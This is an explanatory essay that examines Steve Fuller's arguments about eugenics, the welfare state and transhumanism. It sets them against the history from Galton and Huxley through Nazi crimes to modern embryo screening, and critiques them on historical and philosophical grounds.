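# Steve Fuller on eugenics and transhumanism

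## Eugenics from Galton to parental choice, and where Steve Fuller comes in

Steve Fuller (born 1959) is an American philosopher and sociologist who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick. Social epistemology is the study of how a society should organise the making and use of knowledge, and Fuller founded the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987. Much of his later work concerns the future of the human species. He supports transhumanism, the view that humans should use science and technology to go beyond their present biological limits. He also defends eugenics, the project of improving a human population by influencing who is born. He is used to defending unpopular causes, and in 2005 he testified in an American court for a school district that required the teaching of intelligent design.

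In *Progressive eugenics is hardly history*, published in The Conversation in January 2018, Fuller argues that early eugenicists were mostly progressive reformers. He says their central premise, that making people better may require making better people, survives in the welfare state and in the genetic choices of modern parents. He concludes that people in welfare states have in a sense already accepted eugenics and still have to settle its terms, above all whether the state or the individual decides.

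Fuller acknowledges the crimes, naming the Holocaust and the forced sterilisations in the same article, and he calls the early eugenicists' means "ill-chosen". But separating the means from the aims in this way requires knowing what those aims were.

### What Galton proposed

The word "eugenics" came from Francis Galton, an English statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, who took it from the Greek for "good in stock". He recalled in *Essays in Eugenics* that he coined it in his 1883 book *Human Faculty*. In *Eugenics*, a 1904 lecture to the Sociological Society in London, he defined it as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" and "those that develop them to the utmost advantage".

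The second half of Galton's definition covers schooling, diet and anything else that helps people make the most of what they inherit, which leaves room for Fuller's claim that the welfare state grew out of eugenics. But Galton dropped that half in his next sentence and spent the rest of the lecture on inborn qualities.

Galton wanted to keep morals out of his idea of improvement because he thought people would never agree on them. He made the point with a fable about zoo animals, in which predators and prey have opposite ideas of goodness but all would rather be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. For humans he listed health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition. His practical aim was to get the "useful classes" to "contribute more than their proportion to the next generation". The fable does not support that aim, because a shared preference for health does not show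 which classes are useful. Galton simply proposed to sort families by their "civic usefulness". Class and race were both part of the programme from the start. He hoped a better stock would suit Britain's "vast imperial opportunities", and he wrote of "barbarous races" disappearing on contact with civilisation.

His methods, however, were mild. He wanted scholars to spread what they knew about heredity, work out how fast different classes had bred in the past, and compile a "golden book" of large, thriving families ("large" meant at least three grown sons). He thought public opinion would then prevent most unsuitable marriages, if neighbours frowned on them as some already frowned on marriages between cousins. In time, he thought, eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". Galton did not propose sterilisation in the lecture, and he warned that hasty action would discredit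 the science.

Historians divide such measures into positive eugenics, which encourages some people to have children, and negative eugenics, which discourages or prevents others from having them. Galton's lecture is almost entirely about positive eugenics, apart from its disapproval of bad matches. American enthusiasts promoted positive eugenics at county fairs, where "fitter families" competed for prizes much as livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Legislators, however, took up negative eugenics.

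### Who supported it

Eugenics movements grew up in at least two dozen countries between 1900 and 1925, according to Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), part of a series that Fuller co-edits. The movements owed much to eugenicists' fears that civilisation had stopped natural selection by caring for the weak, and that the poor were having more children than the educated.

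One can see why people who believed in planning found the idea congenial. Sidney Webb was a leader of the Fabians, the British socialists who wanted gradual reform from above, and he wrote in 1910 that no consistent eugenist could believe in laissez-faire: "He must interfere, interfere, interfere!" Lars Cornelissen, writing for PERC, a political economy research centre in London, names as supporters of the movement Webb and his wife Beatrice, the novelist H. G. Wells, the liberals William Beveridge and John Maynard Keynes, and the conservatives Winston Churchill and Anthony Ludovici. (Beveridge later drew up the plan for the British welfare state, which is why Fuller gives him so much attention.)

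Not everyone who supported the movement belonged to the Eugenics Society, its leading British body, founded in 1907. In the Society's files, Cornelissen found free-market economists, who fit Fuller's picture rather poorly. William Hutt became a Fellow in 1926. Graham Hutton joined around 1936 and entered the executive council in 1939. Ralph Harris, who ran the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, was a member from 1971 to 1979.

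Dunér reports that historians disagree about whether eugenics was progressive. Michael Freeden held that in the 1930s it was predominantly a left-wing cause. Daniel Kevles described how, around 1930, a "reform" eugenics with sounder genetics and weaker ties to race and class prejudice displaced an older conservative kind. Dunér doubts that the line was so sharp, and finds that radicals, moderates and conservatives all took up the idea. *The New Eugenics?*, an essay on the ethics of biotechnology, places the most dedicated opponents among liberals and religious believers. Fuller writes that people embraced eugenics "primarily" as part of a progressive agenda, but "often" would be safer. He is probably addressing readers who think that eugenics belonged to the far right, and the evidence does refute that view.

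### Sterilisation and killing

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and many other states followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the targets included people whom officials labelled feeble-minded, insane, drunken or poor, because eugenicists tended to assume that poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were inherited. California had the highest rate, and surgeons there sterilised prisoners, patients in mental institutions and women whom the authorities considered bad mothers. Several states did not officially stop sterilising "feeble-minded" women against their will until the 1970s.

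Scandinavia matters more for Fuller's argument because the same governments there built welfare states and passed eugenic laws. Sweden opened a state Institute for Racial Biology in 1922. Denmark legislated for sterilisation in 1929, Norway and Sweden in 1934, and Finland and Iceland soon after. Britain never passed such a law. The Eugenics Society set up a committee in 1930 to campaign for legal sterilisation, but Catholics opposed it, as did a strong labour movement whose members did not want the urban poor singled out. Fuller's main example of a eugenic welfare state is therefore a country, Britain, where eugenicists had plenty of influence on opinion but very little on legislation.

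In Germany, the physician Alfred Ploetz proposed "racial hygiene", the local counterpart of eugenics, in 1895, and German scientists later visited the United States to study American methods. The Nazi government published its compulsory sterilisation scheme in July 1933, within months of taking power. It encouraged breeding for "Aryan" traits and banned marriages between certain groups. From 1939 its doctors killed institutional patients whose illnesses they judged incurable, people with "lives unworthy of life" in the phrase of the time. The regime went on to murder some six million Jews, along with Roma, disabled people and others. Wester (2020), in *The eugenics debate isn't over*, writes that the Nazis used eugenic ideology to justify the sterilisations, the so-called euthanasia and the Holocaust.

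American states sterilised people for decades without going on to kill them, so sterilisation laws alone can't explain the death camps. Hatred of Jews is the obvious candidate for what else does. Many eugenicists abroad said at the time that the Nazis had perverted their science. The biologist Julian Huxley, one of Britain's most prominent eugenicists, wrote *We Europeans* (1935) with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon to show that "race" had no scientific meaning when applied to Europeans or anyone else. He insisted that he wanted only voluntary sterilisation.

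But his idea of "voluntary" allowed for inducements. In 1931 Huxley and Wells had written that people they considered unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept the operation. This was far from the compulsion Germany introduced in 1933, but it still relied on experts to decide whose children the country could do without.

### Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

Huxley (1887–1975) also gave transhumanism its name. He was a founder of modern evolutionary theory and the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. In the 1920s he favoured the segregation and sterilisation of the "feebleminded". By 1936 he was telling fellow eugenicists that most supposed differences between classes and races came from diet, housing and schooling, and that society should equalise these first. Dunér points out that Huxley had a eugenic reason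 for wanting equality, since once everyone had the same surroundings, scientists could see which remaining differences were hereditary and act on them.

Huxley wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note in February 1951 and used it in a public lecture in Washington that April. A French engineer, Jean Coutrot, had used a French form of the word in 1937 for something rather different. The word reached a wide public in 1957, when Huxley made it the title of the opening essay in his collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. There he wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, which meant "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

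This apparent line of descent proves little on its own, though critics of transhumanism could make a lot of it. The present transhumanist movement took shape from the 1970s onwards, and its members seldom discuss Huxley at length. Dunér instead argues for continuity on the grounds that Huxley and the later transhumanists both believe that humans, having understood evolution, should now take charge of it. Fuller, who counts Huxley among his predecessors, needs this stronger argument.

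Huxley never settled who should steer human evolution. In *If I Were Dictator* (1934), he promised every citizen access to birth control but would also have forbidden anyone to preach against it.

### Parental choice

After 1945 the word "eugenics" became an embarrassment. The American Eugenics Society renamed itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology, and the British society kept its name until 1989, when it became the Galton Institute. Meanwhile, doctors gained the ability to test a fetus for genetic conditions during pregnancy. With preimplantation genetic diagnosis, they can also test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant only those without an unwanted gene. Studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that about 90 per cent of positive prenatal diagnoses in the United States end in abortion. Parents make this choice individually, without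 orders from officials, and genetic counsellors make a point of not directing them.

Most defenders of these practices prefer to avoid the word "eugenics", but the philosopher Nicholas Agar deliberately adopted it in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). Liberal eugenics is the view that parents, not the state, may choose genetic traits for their children. Its defenders say it differs from the old kind because it serves the child or the family rather than the nation, it is voluntary, and parents with different ideas of a good life will choose differently. They add that the science has improved, and Agar calls the earlier views of race, intelligence and heredity "hopelessly wrong".

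Agar argues that parents may choose some of their children's traits, not that they must. He doubts, for instance, that a child with an IQ of 160 is plainly better off than one with a more ordinary score, who may find it easier to make friends. Even if most parents came to select a gene for cheerfulness, he would not let the state require it. He also holds that parents should choose only traits that will help the child whatever life it later decides to lead, and should not make choices that reinforce unjust social norms.

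In *Liberal Eugenics*, a review of the book, Dupré thought Agar had largely succeeded in rescuing the concept, but doubted that parents would have much to choose from. It is undisputed that some genetic errors cause disease, but for traits such as intelligence or musical talent, researchers find only a statistical association between a gene variant and the trait in one population, and the association might be reversed in another. Dupré added that some advantages, such as being taller than others, disappear if all parents choose them for their children.

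Sparrow (2011) raised a more damaging objection in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, accepting for the sake of argument that enhancement would work. Sparrow was responding to John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who go further than Agar in defending enhancement. As consequentialists, they judge acts by their results, and they conclude that parents ought to have the child with the best prospects. They also say that the state should leave parents free to choose otherwise.

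Sparrow starts with the ends, arguing that if parents should maximise a child's expected welfare, one embryo will nearly always be the best choice in any given environment, and all parents there should want a child much like it. The environment includes prejudice. Boys do better in a sexist society, and children with the dominant group's skin colour do better in a racist one, so in much of Europe, North America and Australia the theory would lead parents to seek tall white boys. Savulescu answers that we should respond to injustice with social reform rather than genetic selection. Sparrow replies that a parent who follows this advice gives up some of the child's welfare for a social goal, and putting social goals ahead of individuals was supposed to be the mark of the old eugenics.

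Sparrow then turns to the means. Harris and Savulescu can reject state coercion because choosing a different embryo brings a different person into existence. The child whom parents actually have therefore cannot complain that their choice made it worse off, and without a victim there are no grounds for coercion. But Sparrow argues that a consequentialist should still welcome a public campaign for better babies, which would be hard to distinguish from the work of the old eugenics societies. Parents' choices may also harm other people. Suppose a gene gives partial resistance to a dangerous infection, and an epidemic can be stopped only if most children carry it. Parents who refuse it put other people's children at risk, much as parents who refuse a vaccine do, and the case for compelling them looks about as strong.

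The argument about the single best child does not apply to Agar, who denies that parents have any duty to produce one. Sparrow concedes that other advocates may do better than his two targets. But he also worries that, even without such a duty, once some parents enhance their children, others may have to follow or watch their own fall behind. Parents would then be under pressure from the market, without any government order. His point about taxation applies even more widely. Where taxpayers share the cost of illness and disability, one couple's decision about which child to have becomes an expense for everybody else, which gives them a reason to want a say in it. The parents whose freedom Agar defends mostly live in countries like that, and so do the people who, on Fuller's account, have already accepted eugenics.

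## Fuller's argument that the welfare state grew out of eugenics, 2004 to 2018

In 2004 Fuller concluded, more generously, that sharing costs lets a society look after people who could not survive on their own. He made the case in *Back to the Future with Bioliberalism*, an essay on biotechnology and socialism, and developed it in his book *The New Sociological Imagination* (2006). His 2018 article in The Conversation covers much of the same history but is far friendlier to eugenics.

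### Inheritance and "socialism on the cheap"

Fuller starts with inheritance in the legal sense. Families pass on land, titles and trades, giving their children unearned advantages. He says welfare was meant as a collective inheritance that everyone contributes to and benefits from, whoever their parents are.

He then traces the welfare state to two sources, neither of them eugenic. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor of Germany, introduced social insurance in the 1880s to keep the peace with industrial workers, and gave them only the minimum. The Fabians wanted to spend more, on schools and preventive medicine, and presented this as an investment. They argued that people who had the chance to show what they did best would make the country richer, which would let it fund more such chances.

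In Fuller's account, politicians turned to eugenics when they lost patience with redistribution. The rich kept trying to get their taxes back, and welfare recipients took years to do visibly better, which was a problem for politicians facing election. Eugenics promised "socialism on the cheap", a phrase for which Fuller cites the historian Garland Allen. A government that could arrange for fewer needy people to be born would have less need to redistribute wealth.

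Fuller presents Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, a statistician, as enemies of hereditary privilege. They objected to the House of Lords because one able ancestor could keep generations of mediocre descendants in power. In their ideal system, officials would study family histories and fill the upper house from lineages that had stayed able or improved. This was an attack on the aristocracy, but it would have replaced inherited titles with inherited talent, which is also unearned. A gifted person from an undistinguished family would have done badly under this system.

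Around 1900 reformers could choose between three theories of heredity, and how cheap the shortcut looked depended on which one they accepted. Followers of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. If so, better food, housing and schools would improve the stock itself, and welfare spending would be a kind of eugenics. Galton and Pearson measured how closely children resembled their parents across large populations. Their theory implied that reformers should change birth rates so that families with desirable traits had more children than the rest. The third theory came from Gregor Mendel, who had found that pea plants pass on separate factors, now called genes. If a single factor caused a defect, the obvious policy was to stop people with the defect from breeding.

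In *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001), Diane Paul quotes the American geneticist Charles Davenport, who predicted in 1912 that segregating "defectives" for one generation would reduce their number "to practically nothing". Fuller's pairing of welfare with eugenics fits the Lamarckians best, since they had no reason to separate the two. Galton was not a Lamarckian, which weakens Fuller's argument.

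### Why selective breeding was slow

Fuller calls the 20th century "largely a story of eugenics run amok". He says that early in the century governments could either offer small incentives, such as tax breaks, which did too little, or use force, which was repellent. He adds that eugenicists soon had scientific grounds for doubting that selective breeding would work, but instead of admitting defeat they sought better genetic knowledge and technology.

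Those grounds came from the Hardy–Weinberg principle, which the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg discovered separately in 1908. The principle applies to a large population that mates at random, without selection or mutation. If a gene has two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q that add up to 1, then a proportion p² of people will have two copies of A, 2pq will have one of each, and q² will have two copies of a.

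If a recessive condition, which appears only in people with two copies of a, affects 1 person in 10,000, then q² is 0.0001 and q is 0.01. The proportion of healthy carriers is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0198, about 1 person in 50. Among 10,000 people, the one affected person has two copies of the gene and the 198 carriers have one each. That makes 200 copies, and 99 per cent of them are in people who show no sign of the condition.

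If the state stops every affected person from having children, the frequency falls from q to q/(1 + q) in one generation, which here means from 0.01 to about 0.0099. Each generation therefore adds exactly one to 1/q. Halving the frequency means raising 1/q from 100 to 200, which takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years.

Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* draws the usual conclusion that sterilising affected people would never appreciably reduce the percentage of "mental defectives". But Paul shows that committed eugenicists were unmoved because they did not think feeblemindedness was rare. If it affected 1 person in 100 and came from a single recessive gene, the gene's frequency would be 0.1, and sterilising those affected would halve it in ten generations. The number of cases would fall by about 17 per cent in the first generation alone. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics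 and a keen eugenicist, argued at the time that a few generations of selection would achieve a good deal. The biologist H. S. Jennings, who explained the theorem to the public, wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain", though he accepted that progress against rare conditions would be slow.

The single-gene assumption was wrong, but the theorem gave eugenicists less reason to stop than Fuller implies. It refuted Davenport's timetable, which they quietly dropped.

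### The case against bioliberalism

In the later 20th century, prenatal tests gave eugenics a method between tax breaks and surgery. Fuller coined "bioliberalism" for leaving decisions about life, death and heredity to individuals and markets, and in 2004 he plainly disliked it. He described genetic counsellors as eugenicists in disguise. He also linked their work to Margaret Thatcher's 1987 remark that there is "no such thing as society", since parents now received genetic information and had to live with whatever they decided.

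Fuller took his main evidence from France. In November 2000 the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, allowed a claim on behalf of Nicolas Perruche, who was born severely disabled after doctors failed to detect his mother's German measles. A year later it ruled on a boy with Down's syndrome whose mother had not learned what her scans showed. The court held the doctor "100 per cent liable" for the cost of the boy's specialised care, according to The Independent's *Down's syndrome children have right never to have been born, court rules*. Fuller concluded that French law now treated disability purely as a liability, for which only parents and doctors were responsible.

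But the French parliament had overturned the rulings by the time Fuller's essay appeared. Under a law of 4 March 2002, quoted in a later judgment by the Cour de cassation (2006), nobody can claim to have suffered harm merely by being born. Parents may seek damages for their own loss, but the lifelong costs of the child's disability "will be borne by national solidarity". This is close to what Fuller was asking for. The court refused to apply the new law to the case before it, which had begun earlier. But a local social security office was suing the doctor in that case to recover money, so the family had not been left without public help. The Perruche case was also an odd choice for an essay on genetics, because an infection had caused the disability.

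Fuller next argues that the only way to prevent a genetic disability from ever arising is to prevent the birth of everyone who carries the relevant markers, although most of them would never have been disabled. In the example above, that would mean preventing 198 healthy births for every affected one. But parents can avoid the condition without preventing the birth of every carrier. When both parents are carriers, each pregnancy has a one in four chance of producing an affected child. They can test for the condition, end an affected pregnancy, and later have a healthy child who is a carrier. Fuller's argument therefore counts against trying to eliminate a gene and against rejecting embryos for markers that merely raise a risk, but it has much less force against ordinary testing for recessive disease. His own example, Down's syndrome, usually comes from a new error in cell division, not from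 a gene that healthy carriers pass on.

Fuller is more persuasive when he argues that the welfare state accepts risk while the market reduces it, the reverse of what most people suppose. Parents who must pay for a disabled child by themselves will try to avoid every danger, whereas parents in a society that shares the cost can take a chance. Because the welfare state pools risk, more kinds of people can live in it. Fuller admits that the return on this varies. A clever child from a poor home may repay the cost of schooling within a couple of decades, but the case for special schools and hospitals for disabled people needs "more extended notions of humanity". Here he borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that an unexpected kind of birth can teach us something about what it means to be human.

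Sparrow's worry about taxation also applies here. Fuller wants citizens to settle the matter in public. He calls a society's genetic potential the nearest thing in nature to a *res publica*, a matter that belongs to all citizens. He thinks they should debate genetic policy as they debate taxes on inherited wealth, without demonising each other, and should be able to reverse what they decide.

This would probably not have restrained the early eugenicists. Democratic parliaments in Scandinavia passed sterilisation laws between the wars and later repealed them, but repeal did little for people already sterilised. A democratic politics of heredity needs some limit on what the majority may do to an individual's body, and Fuller's essay does not supply one.

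### Toby Young and the article of 2018

Fuller returned to the subject after a controversy over the journalist Toby Young. In January 2018 the British government appointed Young to the board of the Office for Students, the new regulator of English universities. Critics found crude remarks about women in his old posts, and a 2015 essay for the Australian magazine *Quadrant* with a section headed "Progressive eugenics". ShortList's *Toby Young has resigned from the Office for Students after huge backlash* describes the essay, in which Young suggested that once parents could select embryos for intelligence, the state should offer the technology free to people on low incomes with below-average IQs. The Commons debated his appointment on 8 January, and he resigned the next morning, according to UK Parliament's *Urgent Question on appointment of Toby Young* (2018).

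Many of Toby Young's critics treated the word "eugenics" as sufficient grounds for objecting. *Toby Young, eugenics, IQ and the poor (part 1)* (2018), a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, cites a tweet by the politician Vince Cable, who listed "backs eugenics" among Young's faults without saying what was wrong with it. Young's scheme combined state funding with parental choice, but officials would still have decided whose children most needed improving.

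Fuller responded that month with his article in The Conversation. He points out that Mexico, Iran and China took up eugenics without any white supremacism. He argues that the idea of equal opportunity comes from Galton, who wanted the state to remove inherited social arrangements that stopped people from showing their true potential. He also argues that Beveridge's "cradle to grave" welfare brought into government the eugenicists' comprehensive approach to the conception, improvement and end of life.

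Some of this contradicts what Fuller had written before. In 2004 he described Galton as a self-styled "scientific socialist", but in 2018 he has him thinking "in good liberal capitalist fashion". He had presented eugenics as a cheap substitute for redistribution, and now presents it as the source of the welfare state. Bioliberalism had been part of a "great leap backward", but he now writes that it "may or may not be welcomed" as the latest phase of progressive eugenics. The article does not mention disabled people, whose claims on society gave the earlier essay much of its moral force. He may have judged that readers in the middle of a scandal needed a short corrective more than a theory of socialism, but the article still leaves out his earlier warning about bioliberalism.

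### Equal opportunity

The historical claim about equal opportunity is the weaker of the two. French revolutionaries had declared public offices open to talent in 1789, before Galton was born. Fuller had earlier credited the idea to liberals who believed that everyone has "the same innate capacities" and lacks only the chance to use them, whereas Galton thought innate capacities differed enormously.

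Some eugenicists did want to widen opportunity. In an early talk quoted in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Fisher said that society should select talented men "from whatever class they may be born in" and help them to rise. He recommended observing children in the uniform surroundings of the elementary school and giving special facilities to those with marked ability. But he also wanted such men to marry women of their own intellectual class and have more children than everybody else, so he valued opportunity as a way to find good heredity and make it more common in the nation.

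Others doubted that opportunity would achieve much. Edith Corry (1922) wrote in *Eugenics and Public Health*, "Men are not born equal." She thought that even the most lavish spending on housing, food and infant welfare would never by itself solve the problem of "national degeneracy". Fuller is right that eugenicists attacked unearned privilege, but liberals and socialists had attacked it before them.

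### Beveridge and the welfare state

Fuller has better evidence on Beveridge. Beveridge gave the Eugenics Society's annual Galton Lecture in February 1943, the month the Commons debated his plan for social insurance. According to Indy Bhullar's *Eugenics and the welfare state*, Beveridge tried to persuade his audience that children's allowances would not harm the national stock. He told them that richer families had fewer children, so "economic success means biological failure". He argued that allowances would help poorer families with "good virtues" to keep their children at school and move into the middle class. The sums were too small to persuade professionals to have more children, so he proposed separate occupational schemes for them, like the one he had set up for academic staff at the London School of Economics.

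Beveridge was a eugenicist and saw eugenic uses for his plan. But he had to reassure the Society because a universal safety net was, in Bhullar's words, "starkly at odds" with what most eugenicists believed. They wanted to make it harder for the "unfit" to have children, and he was offering every family eight shillings a week per child. Alex Aylward recounts in *R. A. Fisher, eugenics, and the campaign for family allowances* that Fisher had campaigned between the wars for allowances that would raise the birth rate of the middle and upper classes. The allowances Parliament approved in 1945 paid rich and poor the same.

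Beveridge's report also gives a plainer reason for children's allowances. Beveridge explains in *Children's Allowances* that wages do not depend on how many children a worker has, so they cannot guarantee a minimum income to families of every size. The phrase "cradle to grave" described the range of misfortunes that the insurance would cover.

Historians also credit others with creating the welfare state. Susan Pedersen, in the *London Review of Books* (2018), half-seriously nominates Alfred Watson, a forgotten government actuary, as the main architect of the British system, because he insisted that people pay contributions to qualify for benefits and Beveridge kept that rule. The Labour minister Aneurin Bevan created the National Health Service, which covers everyone and is funded by taxes. Pedersen was reviewing Chris Renwick's *Bread for All*, a history of the welfare state that includes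 flirtations with eugenics in one of its three main threads. She adds that every advanced industrial society built a welfare state in the 20th century. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* describes the British eugenics movement's early influence on policy as "minor successes": a 1913 law for confining the "feeble-minded" and tax rebates for parents.

Fuller's claim still holds in a narrower form. Eugenics and welfare were compatible, and sometimes the same people wanted both, though this does not show that one produced the other. Pearson (1912), in *The Cavendish Lecture*, complained that critics accused him of wanting to let weak infants die. He replied that everyone born has a right to live, but not everyone has a right to reproduce, and called this the "better-not-born" principle. A generous welfare state can be built on that principle as long as it controls who enters, and the Scandinavian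 governments did something of the kind.

Even if Fuller were right about the welfare state's origin, his claim that people in welfare states have "in a sense" accepted eugenics would not follow. A patient who uses the health service has accepted free treatment, whatever Beveridge told the Eugenics Society. Iain Macwhirter, in a review of *Bread for All*, defends Beveridge on the grounds that what reformers did counts for more than their wrong thinking. That reasoning protects the welfare state from guilt by association, but it also means Fuller cannot use the welfare state's good name to make eugenics look better.

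### Was eugenics a pseudoscience?

In The Conversation Fuller also objects to calling eugenics a pseudoscience. He uses the philosopher Karl Popper's test, by which a pseudoscience is a belief that no evidence could refute. Eugenicists made claims that critics showed to be false, using standards the eugenicists themselves had introduced. He therefore prefers to call eugenics a research programme "blighted by many false theories".

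Paul's history supports him on the facts. In 1913 and 1914 David Heron, a colleague of Pearson's, published a detailed attack on Davenport's methods. Most of the scientists who worked out that many genes may influence one trait were also eugenicists. By Popper's test, much of eugenics was science, though some of it was bad science.

But the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who made "research programme" a technical term, did not use it as praise. He thought that scientists protect a core of belief by adjusting the assumptions around it, and that a programme is degenerating when the adjustments only save the core from evidence against it. The response to Hardy–Weinberg seems to fit that description, since the prediction changed but the policy did not. No experiment could have refuted some of the core anyway, such as Jennings's view that every case prevented is a gain, because that is a judgement about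 which lives are worth having.

Paul attributes the decline of eugenics mainly to politics, first to revulsion at Nazi crimes and later to the civil rights, patients' rights and women's movements, which made reproduction a private matter. Better science did not cause the decline. In the 1950s and 1960s, several eminent scientists called for control over human reproduction, including Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the geneticist H. J. Muller. Fuller's remark that eugenics was "hoist by its own petard" therefore describes what happened to its theories better than it explains its fall from favour. The public rejected eugenics mostly for moral reasons, which would have stood even if the genetics had been right.

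### Who decides now

Fuller argues that today scientific knowledge has grown, the state's authority has shrunk, and people want to apply eugenics for themselves. Since 2018, American companies have provided a good example by selling polygenic embryo screening, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants to estimate an embryo's chances of developing common diseases. Parents then choose an embryo without direction from the state. WYSU (2026) reports that one of the companies, Herasight, also predicts height, body mass index and longevity. At least two firms test for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026).

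In Britain, Fuller's own example of a eugenic welfare state, the government still controls this decision. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, confirmed in September 2025 in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that polygenic embryo screening is unlawful there. But according to a *Guardian* report carried by Magzter, British patients have found they can get round the ban by using data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it abroad, and Herasight says it has worked with couples at British clinics.

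The company charges $50,000 to assess any number of embryos, on top of the cost of IVF. Few couples can afford that, so for now the choice has passed mainly to wealthy individuals. If the scores are any good, which the British regulator doubts, those parents can buy their children a biological advantage, a new form of the unearned inheritance that troubled Fuller in 2004.

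## Nazism, human enhancement and Humanity 2.0, 2006 to 2011

In 2004 Fuller complained that bioliberalism left families to carry their own genetic risks. He added a darker complaint in 2006, in a chapter of *The New Sociological Imagination* titled "Might we become Nazis in Paradise?" (chapter 14). The title refers to well-intentioned people, not Hitler's admirers. These people regard humans as one species among many, or leave heredity to private choice.

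### Racial hygiene and ecology

Fuller discusses Alfred Ploetz's idea of racial hygiene. Ploetz extended public hygiene from clean water and sewers to heredity, treating the race itself as the patient and valuing individuals for what they passed on. Fuller links this to ecological thought, which treats a whole environment as the patient and humans as only part of it. He then imagines a Nazi state that never carried out the Holocaust, and suggests that it might have come close to what some ecologists now want.

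Fuller intends this as a warning. Most people know Nazism mainly for the Holocaust, and anyone who would never commit such a crime can feel distant from the rest of Nazism. He imagines Nazism without the Holocaust to ask who would still object to it, and on what grounds.

Fuller gives more of the reasoning in *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies* (2009), a paper on research policy. He criticises John Harris, a defender of enhancement whom Sparrow also attacked, for not seeing where his premises lead. Harris is a utilitarian who would leave people free to enhance themselves. But a utilitarian who adds up welfare across a whole society has no built-in reason to respect anybody's body. Using an ailing person for spare parts might do more good than continuing to treat them. The political theorist Steven Lukes had satirised this outlook in a novel about a country called Utilitaria,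 whose citizens think of their legacy as the organs they can leave to fitter people.

Fuller thinks a consistent Darwinian would go further and count all animals, since their genomes differ from ours by no more than 5 per cent. (The figure is about right for chimpanzees but wrong for animals in general.) He associates this step with Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation. A government might then cull some humans to keep the ecology in balance. Fuller calls this a nightmare, and says Nazi Germany was the first society that claimed to act on such a principle.

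The history supports Fuller only in part. The blogger Rick Searle, one of his sharpest critics, summarises Timothy Snyder's *Black Earth* in *Was Nazi Evil Unique?*, on Utopia or Dystopia. According to Snyder, Hitler wanted to submit politics to nature. He saw humans as animals in an endless struggle between races, and blamed the Jews for the idea that people could rise above it. So Fuller is right that the Nazis denied humanity any special standing. But Hitler wanted land so that Germans could live as well as Americans, an aim few ecologists share. He wanted the Jews dead because he believed they had corrupted the natural order, which has little to do with balancing one species against another. When the war turned against Germany, its allies dropped their anti-Jewish policies, but Germany sped up the killing even though this harmed Germany.

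If Snyder is right, the murder of the Jews followed from the Nazi idea of nature, and it is hard to say what would have been left of Nazism without it. Fuller's account fits the Nazis' killing of institutional patients better than it fits the murder of the Jews.

The counterfactual also leaves out a premise. Someone who believes there are too many people may conclude only that contraception should be cheaper. To arrive at Nazi policy, that person would also have to believe that the state may override individuals for the sake of the whole, and an ecologist can reject that without contradiction.

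Fuller's warning to bioliberals does not depend on state action. In a note to the 2009 paper, he says that chapter 14 also covers a culling that could happen "diffusely", as individual choices add up. Prenatal screening makes this plausible, given how many American parents end a pregnancy after a positive test. But to cull is to kill members of a herd, and parents who choose one embryo over another have killed nobody unless embryos already count as persons. Fuller partly admits this when he suggests that some stem cell research already harvests material from the victims, "at least from a natural law standpoint". He could have relied on the weaker claim that a society may lose a whole kind of person without anyone deciding that it should. This was already his worry about disability in 2004, and it does not require a comparison with the Nazis.

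### Eugenics and converging technologies

Most of the 2009 paper is about "converging technologies", the policy term for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science used in combination. In a 2002 report for the US National Science Foundation, the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Bainbridge proposed using them to improve human performance. European officials were warier and talked of shaping societies. Fuller reused parts of the paper, at times nearly word for word, in *Humanity 2.0* (2011), whose title is his name for the human condition once biology and technology can remake it.

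Fuller thinks governments like enhancement because it might rescue the finances of the welfare state. In the 1970s they worried that too many people were consuming too much, and some commentators called for population control and perhaps a return to eugenics. Since the 1990s they have worried about pensions, which people would draw later if they stayed fit and productive for longer. This is close to the "socialism on the cheap" of his earlier essay, except that the state would now save money by improving the people it already has.

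Fuller sees a precursor of this in Henri de Saint-Simon, the French social theorist who in 1814 proposed running Europe as a single corporation under scientific managers. Adam Smith had complained of landowners who collected rent and left their land unproductive. On Fuller's account, Saint-Simon applied the same complaint to bodies, reasoning that owning a body does not make a person competent to use it, so self-ownership could be a barrier to productivity. Fuller calls this a "perverse spin" on the idea of liberty, but also says that Saint-Simon was ahead of his time from the standpoint of converging technologies.

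Fuller says that the eugenicists Galton, Pearson, Fisher and Huxley all agreed that being human did not by itself make a trait worth preserving. He classes them as positive eugenicists, and associates negative eugenics primarily with culling, which the Nazis took to the extreme. That division leaves out sterilisation, which Huxley had once favoured.

### People as means

In the most disputed sentence of *Humanity 2.0*, Fuller writes that the history of eugenics matters to human enhancement because it establishes a view of human beings "not as ends in themselves" but as means of producing benefits. Searle quotes the sentence from page 142 in his review, *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0*, on Utopia or Dystopia, and presents it as Fuller's reason for rehabilitating eugenics.

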